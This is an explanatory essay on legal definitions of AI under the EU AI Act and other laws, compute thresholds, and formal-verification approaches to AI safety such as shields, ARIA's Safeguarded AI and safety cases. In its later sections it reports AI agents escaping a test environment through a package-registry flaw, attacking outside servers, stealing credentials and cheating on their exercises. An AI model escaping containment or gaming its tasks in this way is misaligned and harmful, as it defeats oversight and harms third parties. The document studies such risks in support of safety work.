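The last argument is that people care about effects. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. It relied mainly on simple arithmetic, spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year and treating the result as their actual fortnightly earnings. Someone who received a false debt notice had no reason to care whether a neural network or a formula had produced it. A public debate confined to machine learning would have left out the scheme.

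The technique starts to matter when someone tries to fix the problem. Critics of Robodebt could identify the faulty rule and show with one example that it gave the wrong answer for people with irregular incomes. If a neural network had made the decisions, there might have been no such rule to find, and investigators would have had to estimate error rates from many cases. People who have to prevent harm therefore need to know more about the technique than people who want protection from it.

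### Which of these disputes evidence could settle

An experiment could test whether naming the checker prevents misplaced credit. Researchers could give one group the AP sentence about Claude, a second group the same sentence with "Lean" in place of "Claude", and a third group a version with only "AI". They could then ask each group how much they would trust an unchecked answer from a chatbot. If the groups gave the same answers, the critics' concern about wording would look exaggerated, at least for a single news story. Another version could explain what Lean does, to test whether readers need an explanation of the checker or only its name.

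A similar experiment could compare reporting that follows Georgetown's rules with ordinary reporting. Participants should answer factual questions about a real system, since a change in trust alone would not show that they understood it better. To learn about policy, researchers would have to ask about specific proposals and see whether the answers change with the name used for the technology. The results would still measure only public opinion, and legislators may respond to other things.

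Evidence is less useful for deciding whether to name a field after its goal or its methods. Suchman's objection is partly about who gains from the name, and historians can investigate whether it brought in money, as Haigh has done. But someone could accept that history and still find "AI" a useful word. Nestor Guillen, a mathematician quoted by AFP, thought Alpöge's account of working back and forth with Claude showed AI acting "more like a tool" and helped to dispel "this idea of the machine god". Alpöge described in detail who did what, and used the product's ordinary name.

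## How laws define AI, and which systems they cover

A law that regulates AI must define which systems it covers, because its requirements apply only to those systems. New York City's council created a task force in 2017 to examine the city's use of AI, and its members soon struggled to decide which "automated decision systems" to include. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), a think tank, one city agency objected that the definition might cover spreadsheet formulas. By the end of its eighteen-month term, the task force aimed only to define the systems that needed oversight.

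The European Union had the same difficulty with its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its lawmakers first defined AI by a list of techniques, but the final definition depends mostly on whether a system "infers".

### From a list of techniques to a single verb

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 defined an AI system as software developed with at least one technique listed in an annex. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches (including deductive engines and expert systems), statistical approaches, and search and optimisation. The software also had to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by people. This definition plainly covered both families of AI, but it also covered a lot of ordinary software, since any program that estimates a trend uses a statistical approach. The International Center for Law &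 Economics, or ICLE (2022), warned that such definitions could turn the Act into a law governing all software.

In a compromise draft, the member states' governments removed the annex and moved machine learning and logic-based approaches into the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. The final Act does not name logistic regression, a standard statistical method, as a kind of machine learning, although that draft did, according to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026).

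Under Article 3(1) of the final Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. Most of these conditions exclude very little software, so whether a program counts as an AI system depends almost entirely on whether it "infers". All software runs on machines, and "may" means that a system need not adapt. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) add that a program has enough autonomy if it produces an output by itself from data that a person typed in.

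Recital 12's explanation of the word is contradictory. It excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons", yet it includes those that "infer from encoded knowledge", and people usually encode knowledge by writing rules. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report pointed out this contradiction when the Commission published its draft guidelines in February 2025, and said the draft made it worse. The Commission formally adopted the guidelines that July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

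The guidelines exclude four groups of systems: those that improve mathematical optimisation, those that do basic data processing, those that use classical heuristics, and those that make simple predictions. Their examples include database filters, sales dashboards, and a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

### Four systems put to the test

Language models are easy to classify as AI. The guidelines mention models that learn to predict the next token as an example of machine learning, which is one of the techniques that enable a system to infer.

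A hand-written rule engine that only carries out instructions is nearly as easy to classify. The guidelines exclude programs that follow "fixed human-programmed rules" without machine learning or logic-based inference, so a program that applies the rule "if the meal cost more than $60, reject the claim" is not AI. But the programmer could instead store the policy as logical statements and have a general deductive engine draw the conclusions. That program would be AI, even if it gave the same answer to every claim, because the Commission's list of AI techniques includes "inference and deductive engines, (symbolic) reasoning, expert systems and search and optimisation methods".

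The guidelines describe some medical expert systems as AI and others as non-AI. One paragraph gives "early generation expert systems intended for medical diagnosis" as a prominent example of AI. Another mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" that rely on predefined rules, but doesn't explain how they differ. A hospital with an old diagnostic program should probably assume that it is covered, because the first paragraph is about what counts as AI, while the second mentions expert systems only in a passing comparison with self-driving cars.

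The solver that checks access policies infers in the strictest sense, because it takes access rules as premises and derives whether an outsider can open a file. The guidelines also cite an international standard that defines inference as reasoning from known premises to conclusions, and the Commission's list includes both deduction and search.

There are two arguments for leaving the solver out. First, the Act requires a system to infer *how to generate* outputs, which the guidelines connect with the phase in which developers build the system. Programmers wrote the solver's search procedure, so the solver did not derive it. Second, the guidelines exclude a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves, because classical heuristics "apply predefined rules or algorithms to derive solutions", as the solver also does. Unlike the chess program, the solver gives exact rather than approximate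 answers, but it would be strange if exactness turned a program into AI. The solver is probably covered because the list names its methods, but a court could reasonably disagree.

### One scorecard with two possible histories

Critics of the guidelines have mostly argued about logistic regression. The method multiplies each fact about a case by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A computer chooses the weights that best fit past cases. Banks often use logistic regression to build scorecards for loan applicants.

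Poretschkin gives part of such a scorecard. An applicant gets 8 points for never having paid a bill 30 to 59 days late, −13 for having done so once and −29 for twice or more. Income adds between −4 and 5 points. Someone who earns 4,000 a month and has paid late twice scores −3 − 29 = −32. The card might count as AI if a computer fitted these points to past loans, but it would not if a banker had picked them from experience, because it would then be a set of hand-written rules.

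The guidelines exclude systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods", and give linear and logistic regression as examples. Data Protection Report took this to suggest that regression itself could be out of scope, which banks and insurers would welcome. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties disagrees in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It reads the same paragraph as excluding regression only when it helps to speed up a calculation, so a system that uses regression to make decisions about people is still AI.

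ICCL also objects to the Commission's reasons. According to Recital 12, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing, but the guidelines describe models that can infer without going beyond it. The guidelines also suggest that a system may be doing only basic processing if it "has been used in consolidated manner for many years". ICCL thinks a system's age should be irrelevant and calls this reasoning "bizarre". The Commission kept the disputed sentences in the version it adopted in July.

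Data Protection Report suggests, as a possible defence, that the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people do not yet understand. This doesn't fit well with credit scoring, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. Lenders often use logistic regression for it, so excluding that method would exempt many of the systems lawmakers apparently had in mind. ICCL's reading makes better sense of the Act as a whole, though the guidelines do not clearly support it.

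Poretschkin tries to make the question more precise by asking how much of a system the data determine:

| Level | What the data determine | Example | Does it "infer" under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Fixed, hand-written rules | No |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Logistic regression | Unclear |
| 2 | Which of several prepared formulas to use | Regression that selects its own inputs | Unclear |
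| 3 | The structure of the decision rule | Decision trees | Very probably |
| 4 | The features that the rule works with, too | Neural networks, including language models | Very probably |

The levels would help authorities treat similar cases alike, but they don't show where the legal boundary lies. Applying them also requires examining the whole process, since a bank may use one method to sort incomes into bands and another to assign the points. Poretschkin leaves logic-based systems out of the scheme, so it can't help with the expert system or the solver. Both would be at level 0 because no data shaped them, yet the Commission's list includes their techniques.

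### Being covered and having duties

For most systems, whether they count as AI makes little practical difference. According to the guidelines, the "vast majority" of AI systems face no requirements under the Act, because its main duties depend on what a system is for. The Act bans a few practices, imposes strict requirements on high-risk uses, and requires openness about some others, such as chatbots that talk to the public.

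| System | Covered by the definition? | A use with few duties | A use with strict duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule engine | Probably not | Any use | None under the Act |
| Medical expert system | Probably | Practice cases for students | Diagnosis, if the program is a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Solver | Probably | Checking a company's file permissions | Deciding welfare claims, if someone gave it those rules |
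| Language model | Yes | Drafting office emails | Ranking job applicants |

The other systems are slightly more regulated than the guidelines suggest. Article 4 requires every organisation that provides or professionally uses an AI system to support its staff's understanding of AI. If a solver counts as an AI system, a company with no other AI would therefore have this one duty.

Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 3(1) unchanged, so the meaning of "infers" is no clearer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened the Article 4 duty, so organisations no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. It also postponed the main high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen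 Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

The amendments changed who has duties. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. A braking system based on a trained network is AI under Article 3(1), and it meets the new definition of a "safety component" because its purpose is to prevent injury. But lawmakers moved machinery out of the part of the Act that applies directly, and the Commission must now write equivalent requirements into a separate regulation on machines. These must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as the rules for other products, so workers lose protection only if the Commission is late or writes weaker requirements. Ståhl and Romani also fear that a further narrowing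 of "safety component" could exclude such brakes.

Data Protection Report advises companies to check first whether their use of a tool is on one of the Act's lists and, if it is, to ask whether the tool is AI. This saves effort, but the hard cases that remain are the ones where a mistake is most expensive. A bank that wrongly decides its scorecard is not AI could face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover once the rules apply.

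### Whether the technique should matter

Joanna Bryson (2022), a professor of ethics and technology, argued against a narrow definition in a *Wired* essay, "Europe Is in Danger of Using the Wrong Definition of AI". Some people wanted to restrict the Act to "complex" machine learning and to reasoning people ordinarily regard as intelligent. According to the Hertie School's summary, *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*, she warned that this restriction could leave systems without oversight.

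Australia's Robodebt scheme, which reclaimed welfare payments on the basis of averaged incomes, shows how an automated system can fall outside the EU's AI Act. The Act lists reclaiming benefits as a high-risk use. But calculating an average by a fixed rule is basic data processing, so a similar scheme in the EU would probably not count as an AI system, and the high-risk rules would not apply. A neural network that did the same job more accurately would have to meet all of those rules. An agency that wanted to avoid them would therefore have a reason to choose the cruder method.

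ICLE's worry about covering all software has less force now than in 2022, because the law imposes hardly any duties for most systems that meet the definition. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, defended a broad definition on similar grounds, provided that the EU's AI Office could adapt the rules to particular sectors and uses. A broad definition still burdens organisations, because each one has to work out whether its uses are on a list.

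Other laws can cover automated decisions without defining AI. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if the lender "draws strongly on" the score. The rule applies whether the score comes from a neural network or a hand-written scorecard. This addresses part of Bryson's concern, but data protection law does not require all the testing and documentation that the AI Act does.

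*How VADER is your AI?* (2024) tested proposed definitions from the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Brazil against examples of AI, other software and things that are not software. None reached the score the researchers considered appropriate for regulation. Such a test can expose a definition that covers too much. But someone first has to decide which examples are AI, and Bryson's opponents would choose different ones.

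Bulgarian judges have sent the Court of Justice questions about the AI Act. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes the dispute, in which a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills and the customer demanded to know how its software had calculated them. The 17 questions in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) concern consumer law and the right to an explanation, and none concerns whether billing software is AI. The right to an explanation applies only to decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, so it is unlikely to cover software that multiplies minutes by a price.

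A second Bulgarian case concerns software that helped an expert write a report for a court. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) describes a program that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters, while EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* describes the software's task as actuarial arithmetic. A fixed calculation could do either task. The Bulgarian court asks whether a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" is high-risk, which treats automation and AI as nearly the same thing. The Court of Justice may not have to separate automation from AI, because the relevant high-risk category covers systems that assist judges, and it could rule that an expert is not a judge.

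### The OECD and American definitions

The EU took much of the wording of its AI definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Sun, Parker and colleagues reviewed more than 80 official and technical documents and traced most definitions in laws and standards back to the OECD's work.

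In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A hand-written rule engine that approves expense claims could meet that definition. In 2023 the OECD dropped the requirement that people set the objectives, added "content" to the outputs because of generative models, and added that the system infers how to generate outputs. The EU then adopted nearly the same definition. OECD definitions impose no duties, so the vagueness of "infers" mattered less before the EU put the word in a law that carries fines.

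The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, a US federal law, bases its definition of AI on the 2019 version. It adds that AI systems perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and use the models to formulate options. The AWS access checker arguably fits this better than a medical expert system does, because its software automatically translates access rules into formulas and reasons from them, whereas human specialists wrote the expert system's model of disease. But it is a stretch to describe reading a list of access rules as perceiving an environment. The Act mainly coordinates research, so companies have had less reason to fight over the definition's limits.

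### Counting operations instead of defining intelligence

Laws about the most capable models depend less on the definition of "AI". The EU's AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations with decimal numbers. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

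California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later training. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act of 2025 also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Both laws contain the term "artificial intelligence", but which models they cover depends mostly on the number of operations.

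Engineers can estimate this number by multiplying the weights that a model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights for any one token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The European Commission could still classify such a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities and its number of users.

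No solver comes near these limits. The proof about Pythagorean triples took about 35,000 hours of processor time. At ten billion operations per second, that is about 10¹⁸ operations, one ten-millionth of the EU's threshold. Those operations would not count toward the threshold anyway, because the solver was searching for a proof, not training a model. A verification company can therefore ignore these rules without deciding whether its product "infers".

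A fixed compute threshold is easy to apply but becomes less accurate over time. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations. A model can also become more useful by doing more computing when it answers, which the threshold doesn't count. The EU's AI Act therefore allows the Commission to change the number. A compute threshold also cannot replace rules about use, because a bank can refuse thousands of loans using a credit scorecard that a computer fitted in seconds.

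## Whether formal guarantees can answer the risks of AI

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to test them and reduce the risks they find, but not to prove that the models are safe. Some researchers think proof should be the standard. Two bad arguments about this idea sound reasonable because automated reasoning and machine learning are both called "AI".

People have formally verified some things called AI, including proof checkers, small neural networks and a compression library that Claude wrote. In each case someone had a formula for what the program should do. Nobody has such a formula for a language model that acts on the open internet. The argument that advanced AI could also be proved safe therefore needs two more premises: that someone can write down what "safe" means, and that a proof can cover everything the model might do.

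The opposite argument, that no AI can give assurance because AI is untrustworthy, relies on an unstated and false premise: that a result can be no more reliable than the least reliable program that helped to produce it. The evidence for the argument comes from language models, which do invent facts. Claude's agents made many mistakes while formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, but the proof is sound because Lean rejected every invalid step. The argument also leaves out solvers, which can give assurance without a language model.

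### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that the only way to guarantee control of very powerful AI is to build it so that it provably meets human requirements. The next year they joined David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and 12 others in a broader proposal called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three components:

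- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier supplies a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The specification can allow for chance. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing.

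The world model can allow for a range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen. If engineers don't know how well a car's brakes will grip, they can include every value from poor to excellent. A proof that covers all of them also covers the real one. ARIA's *Funded projects* calls this sound over-approximation, and it is the same idea as the ranges in abstract interpretation. It has the same drawback. If the model allows too many possibilities, it will include some in which any action leads to an accident, and the verifier will approve no action.

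### A car that cannot cross a line

Suppose an unverified neural network parks a car in an empty garage. Once a second, it speeds the car up by 1 metre per second, keeps the speed the same or brakes, which lowers the speed by 1 metre per second unless the car has already stopped. The car then travels at the new speed for one second. These rules are the world model. The specification is that the car must never cross a line in front of the wall.

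Let v be the speed and d the distance to the line in metres. If the car brakes every second from now on, it will travel

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 0 = v(v − 1)/2

metres before it stops. A small program between the network and the wheels applies one rule. If the network's choice would leave the car with less distance than it needs to stop, the program brakes instead.

Suppose the car is moving at 3 metres per second, 6 metres from the line, and the network outputs a command to keep that speed. This would leave the car 3 metres from the line, and it needs 3 metres to stop, so the program allows it. A second later the network outputs the same command, which would now leave no distance for stopping, so the program brakes instead. The car moves 2 metres, then 1, and stops at the line.

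The proof uses an invariant, as the binary-search proof did. Here the invariant is that d is at least v(v − 1)/2.

- The car starts at rest on the correct side of the line, so v is 0 and d is at least 0.
- When a moving car brakes, d falls by v − 1, and so does the distance it needs to stop. The invariant therefore still holds. A stationary car that brakes stays where it is. The program allows any other choice only if it preserves the invariant.
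- The stopping distance is never negative, so d is never negative either, and the car never crosses the line.

The proof covers journeys of any length and any network, even one trained to hit the wall. Researchers call a program like this a shield. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, tested more elaborate shields in driving simulators. Some handle sensor readings that arrive late. Others work with probabilities, including one that uses a model of how a pedestrian moves near a parking car.

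The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If oil on the floor makes the brakes fail for one second when the car is 3 metres from the line and moving at 3 metres per second, the car will stop 3 metres past the line. Engineers can add oil to the world model and make the program brake earlier. The specification also has a gap, since a car that never moves satisfies it.

### One exploit and every possible run

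One proof is enough to confirm that a theorem is provable, but the claim that the car never crosses the line covers infinitely many journeys. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) uses this difference to compare two events at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment during hacking exercises and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and collected login credentials. In October, OpenAI released its 722 mathematics papers.

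Kang and Kim argue that the same kind of system was at work both times. A model proposed candidates, and a program checked them. In July the candidates were exploits, which either worked or didn't. In October they were proofs, and for the papers with Lean code the kernel accepted or rejected them. What differed was the form of the statement that people wanted to establish:

| Statement | Logical form | What settles it |
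|---|---|---|
| This theorem has a proof | There is a p such that p is a proof of it (Σ₁) | One proof |
| This program has a security flaw | There is an input x that causes a violation within some number of steps s (Σ₁) | One exploit |
| This program is safe | For every x and every s, there is no violation (Π₁) | A proof that covers every run |

A defender has to rule out every exploit because an attacker needs only one, and failed attacks show only that those particular attacks don't work. Kang and Kim prove that better AI does not remove this difficulty. If an automatic search stops after a limited number of attempts on each program, it will miss the flaw in infinitely many unsafe programs, however good its guesses are.

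Like Rice's theorem, this result still allows a proof that a particular program is safe, as the parking example shows. Such a proof is a single finite object, and language models have become good at searching for objects of this kind. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design systems that contain agents so that a safety proof exists before deployment, instead of building them first and looking for a proof afterwards.

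Even then, a proof depends on its checker, axioms and specification, and the mathematical description must also match the deployed system. Kang and Kim trace the July escape to a mismatch between the two. OpenAI had tested the environment on the assumption that its package registry, a server from which programs download code libraries, could only fetch packages. The agents found they could also make it send requests to other servers. A valid proof based on the same assumption would not have prevented the escape.

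The analysis also assumes that a program can determine from a finite record of a run whether a violation has occurred. That is realistic for a rule against crossing a line or sending data out of a test environment, but not for the rule "no harmful act ever occurs", because no program can reliably identify harmful acts. Until someone defines harm precisely, nobody can prove or refute the claim that a system follows that rule.

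### Outside the garage

Critics think these conditions will rarely hold for the systems that worry people most. Floridi cites a 2024 survey in which Dickson argues that formal verification is infeasible for today's opaque models and that safety guarantees are often achievable only in simplified simulations. Floridi also cites a 2022 paper, co-written by Sanjit Seshia, that proposes several layers of checks because complete verification is infeasible in changing, unstructured environments. Seshia later co-signed the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, so the proposal's supporters are familiar with the problem.

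Formal guarantees are hard to give for a general-purpose assistant. If it explains some chemistry to a stranger, whether this causes harm depends on who the stranger is and what they do over the next year, and no one has a mathematical model that can predict that. A world model could instead include everything the stranger might do, but some of those possibilities are terrible, so the verifier would have to forbid the explanation, along with most other useful answers.

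People also disagree about what counts as harm. An electricity company may have to choose between definite blackouts in one town and a small risk of a blackout across the region. A specification that forbids all harm rules out both choices, and one that permits some has to state how much and to whom. Ammann treats this as an open problem for the social sciences as well as mathematics, and wants the people affected to help decide which risks are acceptable.

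Model size is another obstacle. Verifiers work on networks thousands of times smaller than a large language model, and they prove much simpler properties.

Supporters have a good answer to the objection about size: nobody needs to verify the network. The parking shield works without access to the network's weights. Ammann describes the same arrangement for larger systems, in which a main controller does the work, a monitor watches it and a simpler backup takes over when necessary. The proof covers how the three behave together. Supporters also propose verifying the ordinary software around a model, such as operating systems and firewalls, because engineers can state what that software should do.

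This answer helps much less with the other objections. A shield can check that an agent's email goes only to approved addresses, but it can't check whether the email deceives its reader. That would still require a definition of deception and a model of the reader.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest publicly documented test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper". *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) announced that nine teams would develop methods for giving AI systems numerical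 safety guarantees.

ARIA has since abandoned much of this plan. It had set aside £18 million for a new organisation that would train AI to use the programme's tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. He also thought ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing specifications and for producing and checking proofs.

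It then cancelled a second round of funding for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the assumption that developers might keep high-risk AI from being openly available. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. A gatekeeper can't protect anyone from a person who uses a similar model without one. ARIA's stated reasons for dropping the plan therefore concern the speed of progress and the behaviour of companies and governments, not a mathematical obstacle, and they leave open whether the gatekeeper would have worked.

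The results so far are mostly groundwork. Theorists are writing a common definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs, and ARIA expects the definition to be as long as a dissertation. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and chose the most promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners but has not yet produced a guarantee about a working supply chain.

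ARIA has also put £22 million into eight new cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call for these projects, in Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), describes eight-week cycles, each with an independent team attacking the software. The programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves little time to show that such verified software can spread.

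Ammann's case for trying rests partly on a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications. Existing models had to write code and prove that it met the specification. Their success rate ranged from 27% to 82% across three proof languages. The models had no special training for the benchmark, and newer ones probably do better. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, and Ammann acknowledges that writing the right one for a real system "remains genuinely hard". Ammann expects trust to be needed mostly in that step as AI takes over the proofs.

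### What the laboratories offered in late 2026

The leading laboratories have relied instead on safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduced safety cases and a requirement to review a model before it moves from research to staff use and again before release.

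*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases for advanced AI, cites a template for a "cyber inability argument". In such an argument, experts might first list the ways a model could help with a serious cyberattack. Testers then design a task to represent each one. If the model fails the tasks, the developer concludes that it could not give dangerous help. Even if each step is reasonable, the conclusion may be false, because the testers may have overlooked a method of attack or the model may do better with other tools.

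An outside review can show how much depends on such judgments. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A proof checker never returns a mixed verdict like this. METR's reason also becomes weaker as models become more capable, whereas the parking proof would still hold for a far more capable network that could act only through the same three choices.

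Kang and Kim count a statement as assured only if someone has proved it. By that standard, a model that has passed a million tests is no better assured than one that has passed ten. This is too strict for deciding whether to release a model, since a million well-chosen tests are much stronger evidence than ten. Safety cases can also address questions that nobody can yet express as formulas, such as whether a model tends to deceive its users.

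The two approaches can work together, because a proof can be evidence for one step of a safety case. Ammann points out that a regulator would then need good reason to believe that the proof is about the system it is assessing.

### Symbols for people

Regulators need specifications and safety cases because they cannot read a model's weights. In *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, Sun (2026) argues that providing these is becoming the main purpose of symbolic methods. Early AI programs had to reason step by step from simplified descriptions because computers could not store or process anything richer. Trained models capture far more detail, so Sun thinks they need less explicit reasoning.

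Sun gives the example of a crossroads where every vehicle drives itself. The vehicles track one another and could cross safely without traffic lights. Pedestrians still need the lights because they cannot inspect the calculations of hundreds of vehicles, and a city cannot write traffic law in terms of network weights. Sun expects formal specifications to become a similar interface, through which people tell AI systems what to do and check that they do it.

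This describes the role of specifications well, but it understates how much AI systems now depend on symbolic tools. Claude's agents used Lean to find errors in their own work on Fermat's Last Theorem, and no person could have read all 13 million lines. The example also leaves out enforcement. A red light protects a pedestrian only if vehicles stop, so a readable rule needs something like the parking shield to enforce it.

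### Where proofs already limit what agents can do

An AI agent can act only through the permissions and software that people give it, and formal methods already strengthen both. Before a company gives an agent an account, a solver like the one AWS uses can check whether any access rule would let that account open the payroll files. If no rule does, the result holds even if the agent makes mistakes or an attacker controls it, as long as the cloud system enforces the rules correctly.

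Verified software leaves an agent fewer flaws to exploit. Between 2012 and 2017, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called HACMS that built verified flight-control software for aircraft, including a manned helicopter. Ammann reports that expert attackers could not break it. AI agents can search for flaws much faster than those experts could, but they cannot find a flaw that a proof has correctly ruled out. Dalrymple's leading idea for Safeguarded AI was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where internet connections have replaced dedicated wires.

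Proofs can also make it harder for an agent to cheat. According to Kang and Kim, most of the agents in the July incident had already cheated to get the answer to their exercise. An agent that only has to pass tests can write code that works only on those tests, but a proof has to cover every input. Dalrymple expects this to give AI developers a training signal that is harder for models to exploit, although the Lean bugs of 2026 show that exploiting it is still possible.

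None of this stops an agent from misusing a permission it is supposed to have. A customer-service agent needs permission to send emails, and it can use that permission to mislead a customer without breaking an access rule or exploiting a bug. ARIA (2026) makes a more limited claim in its call for cybersecurity projects, that fewer software flaws would make successful attacks harder and let defenders concentrate their limited resources.
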